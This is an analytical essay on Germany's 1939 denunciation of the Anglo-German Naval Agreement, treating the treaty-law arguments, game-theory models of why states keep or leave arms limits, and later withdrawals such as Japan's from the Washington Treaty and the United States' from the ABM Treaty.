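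On 31 March Chamberlain promised British support if any action clearly threatened Poland's independence and the Polish government considered it vital to resist by force. The next day Hitler spoke at Wilhelmshaven, where the navy was launching the battleship *Tirpitz*. He said the naval agreement rested on both countries' wish never to fight each other, and that if Britain no longer had that wish, "the practical premises for the agreement have been removed". Later in the speech he said he put his trust in the German people and not in "scraps of paper".

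That warning, four weeks before the agreement ended, was the closest Germany came to giving notice, and it included no offer of talks. The memorandum is dated 27 April, and Hitler told the Reichstag on 28 April that he was sending it that day. On 8 May, Chamberlain told an MP that Germany had not consulted Britain first, and agreed that it was very unusual to denounce an agreement without notice or negotiation (Hansard (1939)).

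### What Germany argued

Germany argued that the agreement depended on British friendship and that both sides had said so when they made it. The 1935 letters contain no such condition. The Munich declaration is better evidence, but it came three years later and describes what the two leaders took the agreement to symbolise. It doesn't say that the naval limit depended on British neutrality in Germany's other wars.

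Germany argued that Britain had failed to meet this condition by adopting an "encirclement policy" of opposing Germany in any conflict anywhere in Europe. In the German text, printed in *Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939), Germany describes its statements as findings it was forced to make, so its conclusion that it was free to build reads as a mere report of what Britain had done.

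Germany dealt with the two parts of the 1937 agreement differently. It treated the exchange of information as having lapsed, arguing that such an exchange required "open confidence" between the partners. This reasoning was backwards, because governments that trust each other have less need of information about each other's shipyards. Britain replied that the exchange existed to remove unfounded suspicions. Ending it also suited the German navy, which had been sending false figures and was about to start building even larger ships.

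Germany promised to keep observing the limits on types of ship. It presented this as a contribution to avoiding an unlimited arms race, and it may partly have been one. But Germany also had a selfish reason to keep these limits. They applied to British ships too, and such limits restrict an honest country more than one that misreports its ships, as Germany had already been doing with its battleships.

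Germany offered to negotiate again and reach a "clear and categorical understanding". Hitler told the Reichstag that nobody would be happier than he if Britain accepted. He called the withdrawal an act of self-respect and said it was not a matter of "practical material importance".

To show that occupying Prague had not broken the Munich declaration, Hitler argued in his speech that its promise of consultation covered only questions about the relationship between Britain and Germany. The naval agreement clearly concerned that relationship, so by his own reading he had promised seven months earlier to consult Britain before withdrawing from it.

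### What Britain answered

Chamberlain summarised the British case in the Commons on 3 May, saying that the assurance to Poland was consistent with the naval agreements and that neither government had a right to denounce them (Hansard (1939)). Britain did not finish its full reply until 23 June and delivered it in Berlin on the 28th, so German sources use the later date.

The British pointed out that Germany had not consulted them and that nothing had violently upset the naval balance. They also disputed Germany's account of the agreement's purpose. Hoare and Ribbentrop had both written in 1935 that the agreement would help bring about a general treaty on naval limits, and neither had mentioned a political bargain. The British held that its main object was to prevent a wasteful shipbuilding race, and that two countries on bad terms needed to prevent one as much as two friendly countries did.

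The British government answered the charge of encirclement by writing that its guarantees could operate only if Germany attacked the countries concerned. This was the central issue, because the guarantees did not threaten a Germany that attacked nobody. But the reply slightly understated Britain's promise. The assurance of 31 March covered "any action" that clearly threatened Poland's independence and that Poland felt it had to resist, which could include something short of an invasion. Germany therefore had some reason to say that Britain had let another government decide when Britain and Germany might go to war, but no reason to say, as Hitler did, that Britain would oppose it "no matter in what conflict".

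The British reply also did not address the Munich declaration, which was Germany's best evidence. Hitler's party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, seized on this omission and complained that Britain was trying to reduce the agreement to a "mere technical instrument", as the Nelson Evening Mail reported in *British Note* (1939). Britain would have done better to answer that a symbol of friendship is not a condition, and that the declaration itself had called for consultation.

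Britain closed by asking how Germany would protect a new agreement from the same treatment. This question angered the newspaper most, and it called it "a piece of impudence". The Spectator, in *The Naval Treaty* (1939), took the question to mean that Britain would sign nothing more without a guarantee against another unilateral exit. Germany could hardly provide one, because any clause it offered would be another promise, and Britain was asking how it could rely on German promises.

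### Was the withdrawal lawful?

In 1939 no general treaty set out how states could leave treaties. The clearest rule was in a declaration that the European powers, including the North German state that was becoming the German Empire, had signed in London in 1871. They agreed that no power could free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. The Council of the League of Nations repeated this principle in April 1935 when it condemned Hitler's rearmament. By this standard Germany acted unlawfully, because it never asked for Britain's consent.

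Many lawyers also accepted the changed-circumstances plea in principle, under the name *rebus sic stantibus* (roughly "as long as things stay as they are"), but its limits were uncertain. When France relied on it in a dispute with Switzerland over customs zones, the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument on the facts in 1932 and declined to say how far the doctrine was law or how a state should apply it. Germany therefore had a recognised kind of argument, but no accepted authority to judge that argument in its own favour and act at once.

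The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, does not apply to earlier treaties. It is still a useful test of Germany's withdrawal, because its drafters had disputes of this kind in mind.

Article 54 allows a party to leave a treaty as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties, and Germany could rely on neither. Under Article 56, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The words "permanent and definite" count strongly against any intention to allow withdrawal. The two governments also included an end date when they wanted one, as they did in 1937. It is at least arguable that arms agreements carry an implied right to leave, since no state expects to limit its defences for ever, but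 the notice period would still have bound Germany until the end of April 1940.

Article 62 sets strict conditions for the changed-circumstances plea. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the consent of "the parties", meaning both sides. The change must also radically transform the extent of the remaining obligations.

Hitler may well have regarded British friendship as essential when he made the offer, but Britain did not agree to the ratio on that basis, and Craigie had told Ribbentrop so. Germany's remaining obligation, to stay below 35%, had not changed either. A German lawyer could rightly reply that having a smaller fleet than an enemy is much more dangerous than having a smaller fleet than a friend, but the article's test is how far the obligation has grown, not how risky it has become to keep. The International Court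 of Justice took a similarly narrow view in 1997, when Hungary argued that the political changes of 1989 had ended its agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The court found that political conditions were not closely enough tied to the purpose of that treaty. Political conditions were more closely tied to the purpose of a naval agreement, so Germany's plea would have been somewhat stronger than Hungary's.

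Article 62 also bars a party from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other side. Britain gave its guarantees because Germany had annexed the Czech lands. Henderson told Göring in May that the annexation broke Hitler's word to Chamberlain, including an assurance in a letter of 27 September 1938 (Henderson, in *No. 12*). Hitler argued that Czechoslovakia had fallen apart by itself, and that Britain had not objected when Germany and Italy settled an earlier dispute there without British involvement. If Henderson was right and the assurance was binding, Germany could not use Britain's reaction to the annexation as its excuse.

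Even if Germany's plea had been sound, the procedure in Article 65 would have stopped it from withdrawing when it did. A party must notify the other in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then normally wait at least three months. If the other side objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. The memorandum would have counted as notification. Britain objected two months later, within the waiting period, so Germany would have had to negotiate while keeping to the 35% limit. If the British had known about the battleships, they would have had a better case for leaving than Germany did, because a party can end a treaty that the other has seriously breached.

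### What Germany gained

Leaving the agreement gave Germany no additional ships in 1939. Lord Stanhope, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, told the cabinet on 3 May that Germany was building as fast as it could and could not pass the 35% limit before 1942 or 1943. Shortages of steel, other metals, foreign currency, skilled workers and shipyard space had held the navy back more than the agreement had. Germany had already obtained the right to more submarines in December 1938, though until April each extra one counted against the limit for the whole fleet.

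Germany's gains from withdrawing were mostly in the future. It could complete Plan Z openly if it obtained enough steel, and it no longer had to report its building or invent figures for the "H" ships. Hitler could also show the German public that he had answered Britain's guarantee to Poland. But after April 1939 Germany could no longer use the threat of withdrawal to obtain anything. In 1938 that possibility had worried London enough for Chamberlain to write the agreement into the Munich declaration.

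### What it cost

Some of the disadvantages of withdrawing were naval. Losing the British forecasts mattered little, because they had only helped Germany calculate and plan up to a quota it no longer accepted.

The government also reconsidered a plan to scrap two old battleships of the *Royal Sovereign* class. MPs raised this within days of Hitler's speech, and one asked whether the denunciation gave Britain a free hand (Hansard (1939)). The agreement had never limited Britain's fleet, but until Germany denounced it, every old ship Britain kept had raised Germany's allowance. On 17 May Sir Ronald Ross asked what Britain would now gain by scrapping the two battleships (Hansard (1939)). In June Shakespeare said the matter was still open and not urgent, because the ships were not due for scrapping until the end of 1941 (Hansard (1939)).

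Britain's diplomatic response was restrained. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP, asked whether the government would call Henderson home to report, but Chamberlain thought this unnecessary. Lord Chatfield, who had led the navy until 1938 and was now the minister coordinating defence, suggested that it might be better for the agreement to end if Hitler believed that accepting the 35% ratio had given him a free hand in eastern Europe.

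Hoerber attributes the largest effect to the withdrawal. He argues that Britain put the defence of its empire ahead of Europe until the denunciation made Germany's aggressive intentions clear, and that afterwards it kept most of its battle fleet in home waters, within easy reach of the Mediterranean. If so, Hitler's gesture greatly harmed his own position, because it brought British battleships closer to Germany.

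### The effect of Prague

This claim is hard to support because the withdrawal came six weeks after a much larger shock, Germany's action against the Czechs on 15 March. By 28 April, Britain had guaranteed Poland, Greece and Romania, and Chamberlain had announced conscription two days earlier, so none of these steps could have been a response to the naval memorandum. The British government's collection of documents, listed in ibiblio's *Documents Concerning German-Polish Relations and the Outbreak of Hostilities* (1939), dates the deterioration in Europe from the March action. When Henderson complained to Göring about a broken promise a month after the withdrawal, he meant the one about the Czechs.

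Hitler's speech also shows that he knew he had already lost most of the trust he could lose by breaking another promise. He complained that Chamberlain had said he could no longer put any trust in German assurances, and gave this as a reason for ending an agreement that required mutual confidence.

The withdrawal probably had some effect of its own. In Maiolo's account, the denunciation and reports in June of faster German shipbuilding helped to persuade ministers that they had to contain Germany with a front of allied states. This is plausible if it means that ministers became more determined, since the policy itself had begun in March. The naval agreement was also the one German promise that Britain had treated as a test of Hitler's attitude to Britain in particular. Prague had already shown that he would break promises about other countries, and the April memorandum showed that he would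 also drop one made to Britain about the British navy's own safety.

We can roughly separate the effects of seizing Prague from those of leaving the naval agreement by imagining each act alone. If Germany had seized Prague but kept the agreement, Britain would almost certainly have given the same guarantees. If Germany had left the agreement in the spring of 1938, with Czechoslovakia intact, it would have given up the general settlement that both governments still said they wanted. Leaving therefore did Germany much less harm in 1939 than it would have in 1938, because seizing Prague had already destroyed most of what Germany stood to lose by leaving.

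### Why the costs did not deter Hitler

The remaining disadvantages were that Britain would demand stronger guarantees next time, build against the worst case and trust Germany's statements less. These would have mattered to a government that wanted years of further agreements with Britain, but Hitler's was preparing for a war that would end the bargaining. Papers reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project show that Admiral Rolf Carls, commander of the German fleet, wrote in September 1938 that making Germany a world power would require preparing for war with Britain. On 3 April 1939, three weeks before the memorandum, the German high command told the armed forces to be ready to attack Poland at any time from 1 September.

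Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain declared war two days later. The German navy had barely started building the new ships in Plan Z, and it soon abandoned most of them because Germany needed the steel and workers elsewhere for the war.

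## What makes a promise between rivals costly to break?

By April 1939 Hitler had little trust left to lose, and he was preparing a war that would end his dealings with Britain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why those two facts mattered so much and what might make a less reckless government keep a similar promise.

### The value of staying

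Suppose two rivals have each promised to limit their armaments, and each decides every year whether to keep the promise. While both keep it, each receives a payoff of c a year. A party that withdraws receives g in that year, which is more than c because it builds while its rival is still holding back. From the next year the rival builds too, and each receives d a year, which is less than c because both are paying for an arms race that neither is winning. The party that withdrew also suffers a one-off reputational loss, R, because others trust its later promises less.

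The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. A government with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next year as highly as 9 today. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon, as it would if it were planning a war.

For a party that stays for ever, the payoffs c + δc + δ²c and so on add up to c/(1 − δ). It keeps its promise if this total is at least as much as it would get by leaving:

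c/(1 − δ) ≥ g + δd/(1 − δ) − R

If c is 3, g is 5 and d is 1, leaving gains the party 2 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year. With no reputational cost, the party stays if its δ is at least 0.5. For a less patient party to stay, R has to be at least about 0.67 when δ is 0.4, and about 1.78 when δ is 0.1. R never has to be more than 2, because that is the whole gain from leaving.

A period of notice can remove that gain. Suppose the rival needs a year to respond, and a party that wants to leave must announce it a year ahead and respect the limit until then. The rival prepares during that year, so both start building on the same day. The leaver receives 3 in the year of notice and 1 a year afterwards, but never the 5, so it is better off staying at any δ above zero, even if R is zero. Six months' notice would still leave it a six-month head start, and so roughly half the gain.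 This assumes that the leaver doesn't build secretly during the notice period.

The formula also assumes that the rivalry never ends, but a threat of endless rivalry is hard to make convincing. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, imagine a group of oil producers who have agreed to abandon their production limits for good if anyone breaks them. One president breaks them to pay for suppressing a rebellion. She later points out that everyone, including her, is losing money, and proposes renewing the agreement. The others would gain by accepting, and if everyone can foresee this, nobody will be very afraid of permanent punishment. Germany made a similar offer in April 1939, proposing a new naval negotiation in the memorandum that ended the old agreement.

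How much this weakens the promise depends on how soon the rivals return to restraint. With the same numbers, if they do so after one year of rivalry, the leaver gains 2 now and loses 2 a year later, so any party with a δ below 1 will leave. If the rivalry lasts two years, a party will stay if its δ is at least about 0.62, and if it lasts three years, at least about 0.54. The injured side therefore has to refuse a quick reconciliation, but it doesn't have to refuse forever.

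The 1935 agreement fits this game imperfectly, because Britain had not promised to limit its own fleet. Germany stood to lose British goodwill and the chance that Britain would build less than it could. Its immediate gain from leaving was also small, since its shipyards were already full. But when δ and R are both close to zero, the condition for staying reduces to c ≥ g, and a party will leave for the slightest immediate advantage. The chance to answer Britain's guarantee to Poland in front of the Reichstag gave Hitler such an advantage.

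### When the rival is not holding back

So far the party that considers leaving has had something to lose, namely its rival's restraint. Suppose instead that the rival is already building. A party that keeps its promise alone receives s a year, which is less than d because it falls steadily behind. If it leaves, it receives d at once and from then on. It will keep the promise only if

R ≥ (d − s)/(1 − δ)

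The table uses the same numbers as before, with s set to 0, and gives the smallest reputational cost that keeps a party to its promise.

| Discount factor (δ) | R needed if the rival is restrained | R needed if the rival is not restrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

Patience makes a promise harder to keep when the rival is unrestrained. A patient party cares more about preserving a rival's future restraint, but it also cares more about falling behind year after year if the rival shows none. At a δ of 0.9, a government that would keep a mutual bargain without any concern for its reputation will keep the same promise alone only if breaking it carries a reputational penalty of at least 10. Requiring notice helps little because there is no head start to remove, so it only delays withdrawal.

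A single embarrassment is unlikely to outweigh a disadvantage that recurs every year, but a lasting loss of trust might, for example if partners demanded harsher terms in every later deal. If the reputational loss also recurs every year, the party stays as long as that yearly loss is at least d − s, no matter how patient the party is.

It therefore matters a great deal which of the two situations a party is in, but a party that wants the 5 from leaving first has a motive to claim that its rival has already stopped cooperating. Germany made such a claim in 1939 when it accused Britain of encirclement, although British shipbuilding had not upset the naval balance. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment, that a developer holding back alone might make the world less safe. The other side cannot use the formula to determine whether such a claim is true, but it can use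 the formula to see that it should ask for evidence of what the rivals were doing before the party left.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Legal scholar Andrew Guzman's 2008 book *How International Law Works* names three things that deter states from breaking their promises. Thompson's review defines them as reciprocity, the fear that others will stop cooperating in return; retaliation, the fear that others will punish the breach; and reputation, the need to look trustworthy to find partners later.

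Reciprocity is the fall from c to d in the game. It is fairly dependable because the other side only has to do what it now wants to do anyway. A government that sees its rival building warships will want more of its own, whether or not it also wants to punish the rival.

Retaliation is less dependable, because punishing someone usually harms the punisher too, and each injured party would rather another did it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) gives the example of whaling. American law authorised trade sanctions against states that ignored the international limits on whaling, even if they had left the whaling convention. But studies published before the article found that the United States had never imposed them, partly because it had more important business with countries such as Japan and Russia. In the game, retaliation would add to R, but Britain added almost nothing to R in this way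 in 1939.

Reciprocity and retaliation also weaken when a treaty has many members. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a comment on Guzman's book, doubts that any of the three deterrents applies to some of these treaties, such as the one that set up the court. If one member refuses to hand over a suspect, the others gain nothing by refusing too.

Retaliation and a loss of reputation can both leave a state with less cooperative partners. Downs and Jones distinguish the two by where the partners cut back their cooperation. A government that fears another betrayal will cut back where a betrayal would hurt it most, while one that wants to punish will cut back where that hurts the offender most. By this test, Britain's demand in June 1939 for some safeguard against another sudden exit was a response to Germany's reputation, because Britain was trying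 to protect itself in the next naval agreement rather than injure Germany in some unrelated field.

How much reputation a party loses by breaking a promise depends on what others expected of it. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) models this by assuming that other states estimate how large a sacrifice a government will make to keep its word. For example, they might expect a government with a good reputation to sacrifice up to 4 units, and one with a bad reputation up to 2. If keeping a promise requires a sacrifice of 3, the trusted government loses reputation by breaking it. The distrusted government loses none, because others expected it to break the promise, and its reputation improves if it keeps it. If the promise requires a sacrifice of 6, others expect both governments to break it, and neither loses reputation by doing so.

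A party to an arms limit therefore earns no trust by keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice. Guzman's example is a non-aggression pact between Iceland and Lesotho, and Germany's compliance with a tonnage limit it could not yet reach was similar. More troubling for arms limits, R is not fixed. It shrinks when everyone can see that the temptation to break the promise has become enormous, and for parties that others already distrust, as they did Hitler after Prague.

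Guzman's version assumes that other states know how much a party would lose by keeping its promise. They often don't, so a party that wants to leave has reason to exaggerate the loss and make its departure look like what anyone would have done. This may be one reason governments explain their withdrawals at length. Britain could at least check Germany's explanation against British shipbuilding and the text of Britain's guarantees.

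Breaking an arms control agreement may hurt a state more by alarming other states than by losing it partners for the next treaty, though most of this literature treats reputation as a matter of finding such partners. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, proposes that states may also read a violation as a sign that the violator threatens their security. A government that doesn't want any more treaties may still care about this, because neighbours who think it dangerous will arm and form alliances. Withdrawing from the naval agreement probably hurt Germany more by making it look dangerous than by making another naval agreement harder to obtain.

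### Showing that a promise is sincere

These deterrents all work on a party that has already promised. The other side must first decide whether to believe the promise, and words alone are poor evidence because an insincere government can use the same ones. A costly signal is better evidence because it is an action that an insincere party would lose too much by taking.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can send a costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending resources at the outset that can't be recovered whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops. Or a leader can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if they later break their word. Fearon mainly had in mind audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down.

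In the repeated game, a government with a δ of 0.8 would keep the agreement, while one with a δ of 0.4 would leave in the first year. Without an agreement, each would receive 1 a year. Signing gives the patient government an extra 2 a year, worth a total of 10 to it after discounting. The impatient government gains 4, because it gets 5 by leaving first instead of the 1 it would have had anyway.

Now suppose that signing requires each government to scrap ships worth 6. The patient government still gains 4 overall, but the impatient one would lose 2, so it refuses to sign. Any requirement between 4 and 10 would separate them. If the ships were worth less than 4, both governments would sign, so signing would not reveal which one was patient.

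Suppose instead that signing carries no penalty, but leaving carries a penalty of 6. The patient government signs, since it doesn't expect to leave. A government determined to leave would lose by signing, so it doesn't sign. The government with a δ of 0.4 signs and keeps its word, because staying is worth about 3.3 to it and leaving would now be worth −2. The other side still can't tell the two signatories apart, but it no longer needs to, because both will keep their word.

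Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the two mechanisms as a signal and a commitment, and their effects differ when circumstances change. If a new leader with a δ of 0.4 replaces the patient government, the scrapped ships give that leader no reason to stay, because they are gone either way, but the exit payment still does. A sincere party also loses less by tying its hands, as long as it never has to leave.

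Germany scrapped nothing to get the 1935 agreement and put up nothing that it would lose by leaving. The Munich declaration came closer to binding Hitler, because he would have to go back on it in public. But audience costs require an audience that is free to disapprove, and Hitler had no election to lose and controlled the German press. The domestic audience may even have been a reason for him to leave.

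Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states hardly ever tie their hands when they promise to go to war, because they fear being dragged into the wrong one. They prefer to sink costs, which makes a promise more believable but leaves them the choice of whether to fight. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Fearon, by contrast, had concluded that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands, though he accepted that this could lock them in.

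Reiter doesn't extend his claim to other kinds of promise, where inflexibility may be less dangerous. Arms limits seem to fall in between. A tonnage ratio doesn't oblige a government to go to war, but a government that can't withdraw from one while its neighbour arms may lose the war that follows. Fear of that defeat would be enough to make many governments want the option to withdraw.

Real acts often combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money at once and also improves the chance of winning if war comes, which changes what the government will want to do later. In his model, this makes some bluffing possible, whereas pure forms of either signal would rule it out. Scrapping a battleship also combines the two, because the government loses the ship immediately and must start by replacing it if it later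 leaves the treaty.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two other forms of cost. A party commits itself to paying instalment costs over time, while it pays reducible costs at the outset but can later recover part of them. A yearly bill for inspectors would be an instalment cost, and a refundable deposit would be a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a promise more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

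### Why treaties have exits at all

Even states that want a lasting promise often write in a right to leave. Helfer counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is uncommon but not extraordinary.

He explains exit clauses as a form of insurance. Governments sign treaties without knowing how the treaties will affect them in ten years. If they can leave when things turn out badly, more of them will sign, and they may promise more. A navy that would accept a permanent cut of only 10% might accept 40% if it could leave with a year's notice. If the larger cut had only a 50% chance of lasting, it would still be worth more on average than the smaller one.

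But the same clause makes the promise weaker. A party may use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and its partners, knowing this, have less reason to spend money on arrangements that depend on the treaty. Negotiators therefore have to decide how difficult withdrawal should be. If it is too easy, the treaty collapses the first time compliance becomes difficult, but if it is too hard, some states will never join and those that do may cheat instead of leaving.

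Omitting an exit clause does not necessarily keep states in a treaty. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and several communist states had left UN agencies in the previous decade. Helfer notes that they all returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation.

This is a reason to doubt that the word "permanent" helped Britain much in 1935. If the letters had allowed either side to leave with a year's notice, Hitler might have ignored that too. But he would then have broken a plain procedural rule, and would have found it harder to claim that the agreement had lapsed. Helfer thinks states now rarely plead changed circumstances because exit clauses have spread, and a government that can leave by sending a short letter doesn't need a contested legal doctrine.

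An exit clause can lower both R and g in the repeated game. It makes leaving lawful, and Helfer expects a state to lose little of its reputation if it leaves openly, follows the rules, states its reasons and doesn't do so often. A lower R makes leaving more attractive, but a notice period makes it less attractive by reducing g. The government with a δ of 0.4 would leave if the clause cut R from 1 to 0.3 and required no notice. If it had to give as much notice as its rivals need to respond, it would stay even at an R of zero.

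Helfer makes an exception for a party that leaves after its partner has performed but before it has to perform itself. He thinks this damages its reputation about as much as a breach does. His example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could obtain civilian nuclear technology, give 90 days' notice of withdrawal and then use what it has built for weapons. Many investment treaties guard against this kind of exit by forbidding withdrawal for the first ten years and continuing to protect existing investments after a party has left.

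Under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, Britain gave up the Versailles limits on the German navy on the first day and had no protection if Germany later withdrew. Hitler left before the new limit, 35% of British tonnage, had begun to constrain him.

States can also limit how long a treaty lasts, as Britain and Germany did in 1937. An end date lets the parties see how the bargain works before they decide whether to renew it. Barbara Koremenos and other political scientists, whose work Helfer draws on, regard such terms as deliberate choices by governments facing uncertainty. In the final year of the repeated game, though, neither party has any future restraint from its rival to lose, so only its reputation or the hope of renewal stops it from taking the 5. A party that expects its rival to leave in the final year has a reason to leave the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each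 earlier year.

### Escape clauses and their price

Alan Sykes, whose study of trade agreements Helfer cites, argued that escape clauses let negotiators make larger concessions because they are less afraid of future shocks. But a government will use such a clause all the time unless it has to pay to do so. Suppose keeping a promise costs a government 1 in a normal year and 10 in a crisis, and it can suspend the promise for a year by paying its partners 4. It will pay in a crisis and comply in normal years. If suspension cost less than 1, the government would never comply, and if it cost more than 10, the government would never use the clause and might break the treaty instead.

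Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner found such a penalty in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty before 1995. As Helfer reports their argument, a government that used the escape clause had to compensate the countries it hurt or accept retaliation of equal value. Downs and Jones think members deliberately kept the treaty's enforcement weak because each knew it would want to protect its own industries when unemployment rose.

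Germany would also eventually have had to give up other ships in exchange for the right to more submarines, but Hitler ended the agreement before it had to do so.

### One reputation or many?

Downs and Jones think a broken promise doesn't necessarily harm a party's credibility everywhere, so R shouldn't be treated as a single number, as it has been so far. They begin with the example of a teenager who makes a mess of building your website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may not trust him to look after your house either. But if you have known him for years and he has always done his jobs well, you will conclude only that he is bad at websites.

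They argue that states judge one another in the second way. After a state breaks an agreement, other states will lower their trust in its remaining agreements only if those agreements are exposed to the same pressures that led to the breach and the state values them no more than the one it broke.

Downs and Jones's evidence is mostly about how unevenly states behave and how calmly others take it. When they wrote, the United States paid its bills to NATO but was behind on its United Nations dues, and officials in each organisation planned based on their own experience. NATO members fought together against Yugoslavia while some of them were in a trade dispute over bananas. When a few Haitian security men turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that this worried anyone in Germany, because the Germans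 knew that the United States valued their defence far more than a landing in Haiti.

If this is right, R is usually smaller than diplomats say. A state that lets down a weak partner loses little, because stronger partners assume that it values them more. Reputation therefore protects weak states least, although they need that protection most.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used the argument about multiple reputations to cast doubt on reputation as a force in treaties among many states. Guzman replied that separate reputations also concentrate the damage from a breach. Suppose a government cares a great deal about future trade deals and very little about environmental ones. If it has one general reputation, a broken trade promise is only one of dozens of acts that shape it. If it has a separate reputation for trade, the same breach does much more damage in the area it cares about most, but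 its environmental promises become correspondingly weaker.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reputation doesn't matter, but Downs and Jones say only that it matters less than many would like. Guzman also accepts that a complete division between areas is implausible, and leaves open how much distrust spreads from one area to another. Their remaining disagreement is about how widely distrust spreads in a given case, which is a question of fact.

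The events of 1939 can't show whether a state has a single reputation. After Hitler broke his word about the Czechs, distrust spread to his promises in general. The single-reputation view predicts this, but Downs and Jones would expect it too, because Hitler's readiness for war threatened all of those promises at once. He ended Germany's non-aggression pact with Poland in the same speech that ended the naval agreement.

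Downs and Jones make an exception for new states, and for new regimes that break sharply with the past. These have not had time to build up separate records, so others judge them on whatever they have done so far, which gives them more reason to be careful. AI developers are in a similar position with their safety promises, most of which date from 2023 or later. A regulator who sees a developer drop one has few other safety promises to judge it by, but a customer who has used its models daily for years has plenty of other evidence about the company and may decide that the broken promise has no bearing on whether to renew the contract.

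## What has withdrawal cost other states and companies?

Germany's withdrawal in 1939 is a poor guide to the usual consequences of withdrawal, because Hitler had already lost most of his credibility by occupying Prague six weeks earlier. Other governments that left arms limits had more trust to lose and gave the notice their treaties required. The consequences for them varied widely.

### Three exits by the rules

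On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which held its capital ships to 60% of British or American tonnage. The treaty required two years' notice, and notice from any one party ended the limits for all five. Japan said an inferior ratio harmed its security and prestige, and demanded the same upper limit for every major navy. Britain and the United States refused, and in January 1936 Japan walked out of the conference meant to set new limits.

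The notice period kept Japan from gaining a head start, much as the repeated game predicts. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The United States began its first new battleship that October, and Japan began the *Yamato* about a week later.

Japan gained more from secrecy than from leaving. Its navy ordered design studies for the *Yamato* in October 1934, before Japan gave notice, and the ship displaced about 64,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States were limiting themselves to 35,000 tons under their 1936 treaty. In February 1938 Japan refused to tell them how large its new ships were, and they used an escape clause to raise their limit to 45,000 tons.

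American naval expansion then made the exit look very damaging to Japan. Congress authorised a fleet about 20% larger in May 1938, and another expansion of about 70% in July 1940. By late 1941 the Japanese navy estimated its strength at about 70% of America's and expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944. Withdrawal was only part of the reason for the American expansion, since Japan had invaded China in 1937 and the 1940 increase followed Germany's defeat of France. But by withdrawing, Japan had given up a legal limit on a rival that could build several times as much.

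The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had much milder consequences at first. This 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted defences against long-range missiles. Helfer quotes its exit clause, which let a party leave if that party itself decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

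Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The following May, he and Bush signed a treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Russia's one immediate reprisal was to abandon START II the day after the withdrawal took effect. That agreement, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, had never come into force.

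In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences and said Russia had built them because the United States had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If he was right, the main harm from withdrawing took sixteen years to appear. But he had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway. In 2001 Russia was too weak to start an arms race and wanted good relations with the United States, so Bush could withdraw with little immediate harm.

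In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. The convention requires six months' notice and "a full explanation of the reasons". All five cited the growing military threat from Russia, which has never joined. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and the Finnish and Polish ones early in 2026.

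The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross criticised the five states, but their allies did not punish them, and several have announced plans to make mines. The people most likely to suffer are civilians who may later step on a mine, and they cannot retaliate. Russia had little ground to complain, because it had never accepted the restraint itself. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat did not make leaving unavoidable.

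Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave, but under the convention a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country leaving is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The text does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

### Why averages can mislead

Individual cases like these can't reliably show how much harm withdrawal does, because too many other things affected the outcomes. Researchers have therefore looked for an average effect across hundreds of exits, but states choose when to leave, which biases that average both upward and downward.

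Suppose ten governments would each gain 2.5 units by leaving a treaty, but the first would lose 1 unit by leaving, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Only the first two leave. A researcher who studies those two will find an average loss of 1.5, although the average for all ten is 5.5. The governments that would have lost the most are missing from the data because the losses deterred them from leaving.

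A researcher can also overestimate the damage withdrawal does by blaming it for the whole decline in cooperation that follows. A government often leaves because it has already drifted away from the other members, and it would probably have cooperated with them less even if it had stayed.

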